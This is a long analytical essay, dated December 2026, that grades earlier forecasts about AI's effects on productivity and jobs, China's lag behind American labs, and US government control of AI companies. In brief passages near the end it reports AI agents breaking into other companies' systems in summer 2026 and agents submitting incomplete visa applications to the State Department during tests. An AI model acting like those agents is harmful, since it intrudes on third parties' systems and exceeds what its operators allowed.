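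Most American studies also rely on scores of how suitable an occupation is for AI, as a Brookings review describes, and these scores predict actual use poorly. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users said they saved about 3% of their time, but their pay and hours hardly changed. The data ruled out average effects of more than about 2%.

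The Danish and American findings can both be true. The Danish records ended in 2024, before coding agents were common, and an average across workers of all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. Comparing AI users with non-users also misses people who were never hired, although comparing whole workplaces can detect reduced hiring.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
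| AI does the work of beginners | The gap is widest at companies that use AI most, and grows as models improve | The gap kept growing to June 2026, but the study measures exposure, not use |
| Higher interest rates | The gap opens in 2022 and closes after rates fall | Hiring weakened in 2022, but the gap kept growing after the Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024 |
| Remote work | The gap appears in any job that people can do from home, and shrinks where staff return to the office | It fits the difference between age groups, but many exposed jobs are also remote ones, so the causes are hard to separate |

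The gap has kept growing, which suggests that interest rates don't fully explain it, though hiring can take a long time to recover. To separate the effects of AI and remote work, researchers need to study jobs where the two don't overlap, such as work that people do from home but AI does badly. Records of AI use at individual companies would be even better evidence. If similar firms with the same office rules got AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring, and each hired fewer beginners soon afterward, AI would almost certainly be the cause. AI probably contributes to the gap, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19% it explains.

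### What did the AGI-race camp say about jobs and growth?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote much more about power and security than about employment, and he did not forecast the unemployment rate. He did forecast that AI could do nearly all remote work by 2027. The lack of widespread job losses in 2026 doesn't refute that forecast, because the deadline has not passed and companies might be slow to use such a system. But payroll records so far show no sign that most remote jobs are about to disappear.

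He thought that superintelligence, combined with robots, might make the economy grow by 30% a year or more, doubling it in less than three years. American business output grew by an ordinary 2.3% in the year to September 2026, but his forecast depends on superintelligence, which nobody has built. He also accepted that regulation could delay the boom.

Amodei was more cautious in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described 20% annual growth in poor countries as a dream scenario that would need both powerful AI and good economic policy. He expected people to remain useful in the short run even if AI could do most of a job, since they could concentrate on the rest and get more done. That fits the evidence from 2026, although Goldman's economists had said much the same in 2023. His better-known warning, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, dates from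 May 2025, which is too late to count among the 2023–2024 forecasts. The period it covers also runs until 2030.

### Verdicts on productivity and jobs

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: AI adds no more than 0.66% to TFP in ten years | Not yet due | The period ends in about 2034; his share of profitable tasks looks low, but his saving per task looks about right |
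| Hatzius and colleagues: AI adds about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years after wide adoption | Not yet due | By some measures, adoption has not reached the starting point |
| Goldman Sachs: AI measurably affects US GDP from 2027 | Not yet due | The effect should come through use of AI, not through data-centre construction |
| Aschenbrenner: AI can automate nearly all remote jobs by 2027 | Not yet due | The claim concerns ability, so employment figures alone can't settle it |
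| Aschenbrenner: growth of 30% a year or more after superintelligence | Not yet due | Nobody has built a superintelligence |
| Amodei: 20% annual growth in poor countries is possible | Not yet due | It depends on powerful AI, and he called it a dream scenario |

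## How far behind the United States is China?

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones, even though many of the companies that made them had at most a tenth of their American rivals' computing power. Aschenbrenner had instead expected that China could build enough chips and power stations to keep up, and that its main weakness would be algorithms.

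### Estimates of the lead in 2024

Aschenbrenner had good evidence when he wrote in June 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. In Situational Awareness he noted that Yi-Large, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, seemed about as good as GPT-4 but had appeared more than a year later. Other well-informed people thought the gap was wider. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put it at about two years in April 2024, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. But in November Schmidt said that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months.

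Aschenbrenner thought the United States would have to work to keep its lead. He thought 7-nanometre chips would be good enough for China because Nvidia had used a 7-nanometre process for its A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made with a 7-nanometre process, gave a half to a third as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia chip. Making the processor itself accounted for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips accounted for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre, so even if manufacturing cost three times as much, the data centre would cost at most about 6% more. He left open how many of these chips China could make.

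*Situational Awareness* argued in its chapter *Lock Down the Labs* that the American lead in algorithms would soon matter far more than the difference between 7-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips. It predicted that unless American laboratories improved their security, they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. It also predicted that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would have "a much harder time competing" once the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods.

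### What does "months behind" mean?

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. Exact matches are rare, because new models arrive only every few weeks or months. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. China is nine months behind if we count from the January model, three if we count from the July model, and six if we count from the date when a straight line between them reaches 105. The blogger scaling01 lists these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* and prefers fitted lines.

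All of these methods measure how long ago American companies reached China's current level, not how long China will need to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that this matched an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older, but that the best American model had already reached 60.

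The choice of test can matter even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

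This method puts results from many tests on one scale and gives a model more credit for solving hard tasks. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on GPQA and 97% against 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell much further behind on tests whose questions were not public, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another language.

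CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the controls on chip exports, so it has a stake in the results. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and an independent analysis supports its findings. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also identified an error that can overstate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

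Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 against 83.4), down from about 9% in May (The Straits Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*). But when models all score near the top of a scale, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index a few weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 points and the best American one scored 65.

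These comparisons cover only publicly available models. American laboratories use some models internally before releasing them and sell others only to selected customers, so the true lead is probably somewhat longer than the public one.

### Four months, seven months or nine

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, which found that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

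Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months is the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026. That lag equals eight points on the index. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and seven points. The lag between open and closed models differs from the one between China and the United States, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. People often treat the two as the same because Chinese companies make most of the best open models.

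The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. That estimate covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
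| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, 2026, via NDTV | Chinese open models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. On 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached between 28 and 29. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary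 customers can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap is therefore smaller for a criminal with no special access than it was in these tests.

Most of the catching up seems to have happened by early 2025, and later estimates differ too much in method to show whether the gap is still closing. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, but the first capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's first one. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that open models had halved their catch-up time with each generation. More recent evidence is less favourable to China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the lag could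 grow to nine months as computing power becomes harder to rent.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek-R1 changed most people's minds. It came out on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million and concluded that the industry might need far fewer chips.

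That figure was accurate but narrow. It came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the ordinary language model on which it built R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $6 million figure is the rental price of the final training run. It excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek's report stated, as well as salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Those omissions are large, because AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again for computing alone. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A tenfold saving would be impressive, but it is far smaller than the saving suggested by comparing $6 million with an American laboratory's whole budget.

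Some of that efficiency was DeepSeek's own work. While a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier word, and this takes up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the stored information, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. Its other well-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training then rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others:

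advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, whereas older methods usually trained a second large model to estimate how well an attempt was going. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1 to the public. This timing is good evidence that DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for reasoning and didn't simply copy o1.

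American companies also allege that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this, and Epoch reports that Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. Both accusers compete with these companies, and several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used contained some.

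Distillation works. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba on R1's answers, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. Epoch estimates that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It concludes that distillation could cut a company's computing costs by a factor of several, but probably not ten, and that the company would still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

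### The gap in chips and money

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch, and OpenAI spent even more. China's biggest technology companies are richer than MiniMax and Zhipu, but they spend far less than their American counterparts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned capital spending of about $23 billion for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much every ten days in the third quarter. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years, which is roughly three weeks of spending by the four American companies at that rate.

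China can't easily buy or make the chips either. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Some private analysts thought Huawei's output was several times higher. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. Tom's Hardware lists the upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) at low precision and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50, so China would need perhaps 20 Huawei chips to replace one Rubin. Aschenbrenner assumed in his argument about cost that SMIC could produce enough chips, but by late 2026 it still couldn't.

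His argument about electricity had the same problem. He expected power to be a bigger obstacle than chips, and noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. China now generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that this helps China less than people assume, because cheap power can make inefficient chips affordable to run but can't make up for a shortage of chips. Industry already uses nearly two thirds of China's electricity. The largest Chinese data centre in Epoch's records is still far smaller than Colossus 2.

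Qian does not think talent will close the gap either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at about an eighth of the American level. Epoch, which looked only at junior researchers, found a smaller difference, with DeepSeek paying about half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic after adjusting for living costs.

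These numbers allow a rough test of Aschenbrenner's most specific claim about China, the tenfold or hundredfold lead in algorithms. By his reckoning, effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, so a lag of seven months is worth a factor of about 3.8. If an American laboratory has ten times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, then:

3.8 = 10 × American advantage in algorithms

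The advantage is 0.38, so the Chinese laboratory gets more than twice as much from each unit of computing. The true figure could be quite different, because a company's total computing power isn't the same as what it uses for one model. If Aschenbrenner had been right about a tenfold advantage, the lag would be two years, and with a hundredfold advantage it would be three. Distillation may account for most of the difference, since a model that learns from Claude's answers also benefits from Anthropic's research.

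### Export controls loosened, then partly tightened

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. The government banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023. It restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after Aschenbrenner had wondered in a footnote why China could still buy it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, partly to stop China from getting chips through third parties.

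The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. In April it had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Chinese companies had also been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but by late 2026 the department had tightened the rules for this. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed new models because it has less access to chips.

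Some forecasts of a growing American lead assumed that Washington would keep tightening export controls. It didn't, which excuses their error for 2026 but doesn't explain DeepSeek's R1. When R1 appeared in January 2025, only four months after o1-preview, the controls had only ever become stricter. However, DeepSeek trained V3, R1's base model, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year because of a weakness in the first rule. R1 therefore shows that the early controls failed to stop a strong Chinese model, but not that tighter ones would have failed. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that a shortage of chips does slow Chinese companies down.

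### Was anything stolen?

Aschenbrenner's deadline for the leak of key secrets passed in June 2026 with no public proof that China had taken an American laboratory's algorithms or trained models. The few proven thefts predate his essay and involved other kinds of secrets. Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, uploaded the company's chip files to his own account in 2022 and 2023. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer who had been about to join a Chinese electric-car company, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets about self-driving cars.

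Chinese laboratories obtained the kind of knowledge that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. He thought the key secret would be whatever came after ordinary language models, perhaps reinforcement learning, and that without it China would get stuck when training data ran out. DeepSeek had a working version within months of OpenAI and published the recipe. It could have learned something from a spy, from gossip or from former employees of American companies, but espionage isn't needed to explain its speed. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and Epoch notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, despite limited public information.

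Distillation is different from stealing a model. A company that pays for Claude's answers and trains on them may break Anthropic's terms of service, but it doesn't get Claude's parameters or training code. Security measures of the kind Aschenbrenner proposed for laboratories, such as vetting researchers and isolating data centres, would do little to prevent distillation, because the company collects the answers as a customer.

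### Does China spread AI more slowly?

In a 2023 article, Jeffrey Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit" that most discussions of its technology missed. China ranked about 14th on average on international measures of a country's ability to produce new technology, but about 47th on measures of how well new technology spreads through the economy. If long-run power comes from diffusion, as he argues in his book, people who count Chinese patents and papers will overestimate China.

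Consumer use of AI in China has grown quickly. The government's internet statistics agency counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 and 515 million by June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The American figure for August 2025 was 54.6%, but it covers only adults under 65, so the real difference is smaller. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, announced in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, but Qian warns that foreigners often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements.

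Ding's argument is mainly about firms and the skilled people who adapt a technology to ordinary work, so surveys of how many hours Chinese employees use AI, and for which tasks, would test it much better than user counts. Low prices should help Chinese firms adopt AI. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven tests than an American model of similar ability. But the price war that keeps models cheap may also leave their makers short of money. China has more than 1,100 large language models, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030.

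### Small model gap, large compute gap

A seven-month lag counts against any forecast in which the United States builds a comfortable lead through better ideas. It fits Ding's view more easily, since a country gains little from inventing something first if its rivals can have it by the following year. It also fits the normal-technology camp's general expectation that no single laboratory will keep a breakthrough to itself.

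Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years but did not promise one, and he warned that a gap of a month or two would force both countries to rush. If superintelligent systems could do decades of military research in a year or so, a seven-month lead might be decisive. Having more chips would then matter a great deal because they could run more automated researchers. Epoch makes the milder argument that as AI does more of the research, companies with more computing power may pull ahead even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. METR's evidence that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, though the measured gap with China has not yet clearly widened as a result.

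Chips matter to the normal-technology camp too, because companies need them to run models for customers as well as to train models. A country short of chips can have excellent models and still be unable to run them for everybody. The compute gap could therefore end up supporting Ding's prediction about China, through a hardware shortage that his theory doesn't emphasise. However, anyone abroad who has chips can run China's open models, so Chinese AI could spread faster outside China than within it.

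### Verdicts on China

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: Chinese models are at best comparable to second-tier US laboratories' (June 2024) | Right when he wrote it | DeepSeek-R1 made it out of date within eight months |
| Aschenbrenner: American algorithms are worth a 10 to 100 times bigger cluster "in a few years", unless stolen | Not yet due | The short lag suggests no such advantage, but undetected theft could always explain that |
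| Aschenbrenner: 7-nanometre chips are good enough, and China can probably make them at scale in a few years | Not yet due | China was still short of chips in late 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner: China can outbuild the United States in power, and so in the largest clusters | Partly right | It has the electricity, but its largest known AI site is far smaller |
| Aschenbrenner: key secrets leak to China by June 2026 | Cannot be scored | Chinese laboratories soon had similar methods, but nobody has shown that they stole them |
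| Aschenbrenner: open models have a much harder time competing | Wrong | Their lag fell from more than a year to about four months |
| Schmidt: the United States is two or three years ahead (May 2024) | Partly right at best | The widest gap Epoch measured was 14 months, and he soon changed his mind |
| Ding: China's weakness is diffusion | Cannot be scored | Consumer use has grown quickly, but his claim concerns firms and has no deadline |

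## Did the US government take over the AI labs?

By December 2026 the US government had bought AI from the leading labs, blacklisted one of them and briefly restricted two of that lab's models, but it did not own or run any of the labs. Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project by the end of 2028, so the evidence so far can only show whether the government was moving towards one.

### Prediction and recommendation

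Aschenbrenner expected contracts or a joint venture, merged laboratories, money from Congress and a secure research site. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that frightening events would come first, such as demonstrations of AI hacking critical systems by itself, or perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The mood in Washington would turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027. The government would then act late and clumsily but on an enormous scale, as it did in March 2020, when Congress responded to Covid by appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

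He also made recommendations, but his forecast could come true even if Washington ignored them. He wanted the project to start a couple of years before AI began to automate AI research, so that officials had time to secure the laboratories. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He also wanted the United States to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own attempts to build it.

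Aschenbrenner's reasoning mixes prediction with recommendation. Most of the chapter argues that only a government could keep spies out, maintain a trustworthy chain of command and make safety decisions in a crisis. These are reasons why officials should take over, and they support a prediction of a takeover only if officials come to agree with them. Aschenbrenner wrote that he was sure they would. He thought ordinary regulation might suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but would be no use once AI was rapidly improving itself.

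### Degrees of control

| Degree of control | What the government can do | Closest case by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules for a whole class of companies | State laws; no broad federal law |
| Procurement | Set terms as a customer | Pentagon contracts; the Genesis Mission |
| Equity stakes | Profit from a company and vote its shares | Intel; reported talks about 5% of OpenAI |
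| Compulsory powers | Order a particular company to do or stop something | Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems; limits on two of its models |
| Operational control | Decide what a laboratory trains, where and with which staff | None |
| Ownership | Hold a controlling share | None |

The order is rough, because a shareholder without a board seat may have less influence than a regulator who can block a product. But Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would be "at the helm", so the government would need at least operational control for his forecast to be right, whatever the project's legal form.

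### Talk of a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI at the top of its recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. Together, the contracts and compulsory powers would have come close to Aschenbrenner's idea, but Congress did not set up the programme.

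At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes it as a national-security partnership presented as a commercial venture, which seems too generous to the forecast. The investors were to supply the money, and the announcement gave officials no say over OpenAI's models, so Stargate doesn't reach even the lowest degree of control in the table.

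The Genesis Mission comes closer to a takeover, because the government runs it. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. But the mission is meant to speed up science, not to build AGI, and AI companies take part as partners and suppliers, so it counts as procurement.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

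In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to comply, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*.

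Amodei didn't, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that Axios' *AI+ Government* describes as usually reserved for foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) sets out the two laws he used, which led to opposite results in court:

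| Law | Whose conduct creates a risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An adversary's | A federal judge in California struck down the designation on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Any person's | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

The California judge ruled that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not an adversary carrying out sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and struck down the order that contractors stop dealing with the company.

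The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it.

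That reasoning could affect other labs, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that officials can now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

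This was a use of compulsory power, but it pushed a leading laboratory out of government work instead of drawing it in. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use technology from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. The Pentagon also had little financial leverage. Even if it had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 0.5% of Anthropic's run rate in May. Cutting the company off from every military contractor could have hurt it much more, but the California judge blocked that.

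### Eighteen days in June

The government came closest to operational control of a lab in June. On the 12th, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

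Officials had kept two frontier models off the market for 18 days, but they had not decided what Anthropic trained, where, or who worked on it. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system of testing frontier models, and ten days later the administration turned to compulsion. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that Washington can change course abruptly, although the quick reversal doesn't suggest a settled plan. The Congressional Research Service quotes analysts who found the process opaque.

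### Shares and private pressure

By late 2026 the Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress had not approved the stakes. The largest stake was 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion, and it did not include a board seat.

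No leading AI laboratory had sold the government a stake, but several people had raised the idea:

- In June, Trump planned to discuss public shareholdings with AI companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed.
- In July, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed the offer with the government.
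- Trump later told TIME "I might" when it asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion at its June valuation. A shareholder of that size could earn the public a lot of money but couldn't tell the company what to build.

The government's informal pressure may matter more than its formal powers. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports that the board allegedly did so under intense lobbying from the White House. Nvidia supplies the AI labs and isn't one itself, but if the report is right, officials helped decide who runs the industry's most important company without owning a share or invoking any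 law.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI from hacking other people's systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called the principles "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them, so the accord is weaker than regulation.

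Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Unlike Aschenbrenner's project, it doesn't build AI. Its name reflects Trump's recent instruction to federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. Its charter's aim is to make better use of powers that agencies already have, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports.

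The job Clayton described was close to ordinary regulation. He said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering whether to make companies report incidents, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Aschenbrenner did expect national-security officials to become involved, and the choice of an intelligence chief fits that, but Clayton described policing the companies rather than managing them.

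The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits and tries to protect American AI from foreign misuse. It has no role in developing models.

### Did ordinary regulation arrive instead?

The normal-technology camp also mixed forecasts with advice. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 against making developers obtain licences for advanced models. In a March 2024 essay they wrote that safety is not a property of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. On this view, rules should mostly govern uses, with medical regulators handling AI in medicine and employment law covering AI in hiring. This was mainly a recommendation, and they gave no date by which governments would adopt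 it.

Congress has done little to control the AI labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that it had enacted no broad law regulating AI and had mostly passed narrower provisions. No new laws had followed the September accord by the end of November 2026, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

The states have done more. Illinois fits the sector-by-sector pattern. A 2025 law there bars AI from providing therapy, and another, in force since January 2026, prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment. California's law of September 2025 instead covers the largest developers, whatever their customers use the models for. They must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in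 January 2027, puts similar duties on developers.

The European Union's AI Act grades many uses by risk and also sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. It can demand information, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. On paper, this gives the Commission more power over frontier models than any American regulator has.

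Governments mostly chose to regulate AI rather than take over the labs, as people who see AI as a normal technology would expect. But many of the new rules apply to the developers of powerful models and not to particular uses, which is closer to what people worried about AGI had asked for.

Some laboratories wanted the government to go much further. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory audits and a government power to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. If Congress adopted the proposal, the government would gain a great deal of control over frontier AI without running its own project.

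### How close is this to the Project?

Aschenbrenner's supporters can point out that the US atomic bomb program also started slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, but the government did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941, 28 months later. At first the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. In December 2026 Aschenbrenner's deadline was still almost 25 months away, so a task force that writes reports is compatible with his account. One of the triggers he expected has arguably occurred too, since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and members of both parties in Congress have called for action.

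But the state has become more involved in a different way than he described. Officials have made deals with individual companies and put pressure on them, without a common plan to build AGI and sometimes working against one another. Axios' newsletter uses the term "regulation-by-contract", which fits the Anthropic dispute well. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Private finance has also weakened one of Aschenbrenner's arguments, that the cost of the buildout would probably force Congress to get involved. The big technology companies were paying for it mostly from their own revenue and borrowing. A government that doesn't need to pay for the computers has less reason to take charge of them, unless it is worried about security or safety. Those worries could still grow quickly if a lab seemed about to build AGI.

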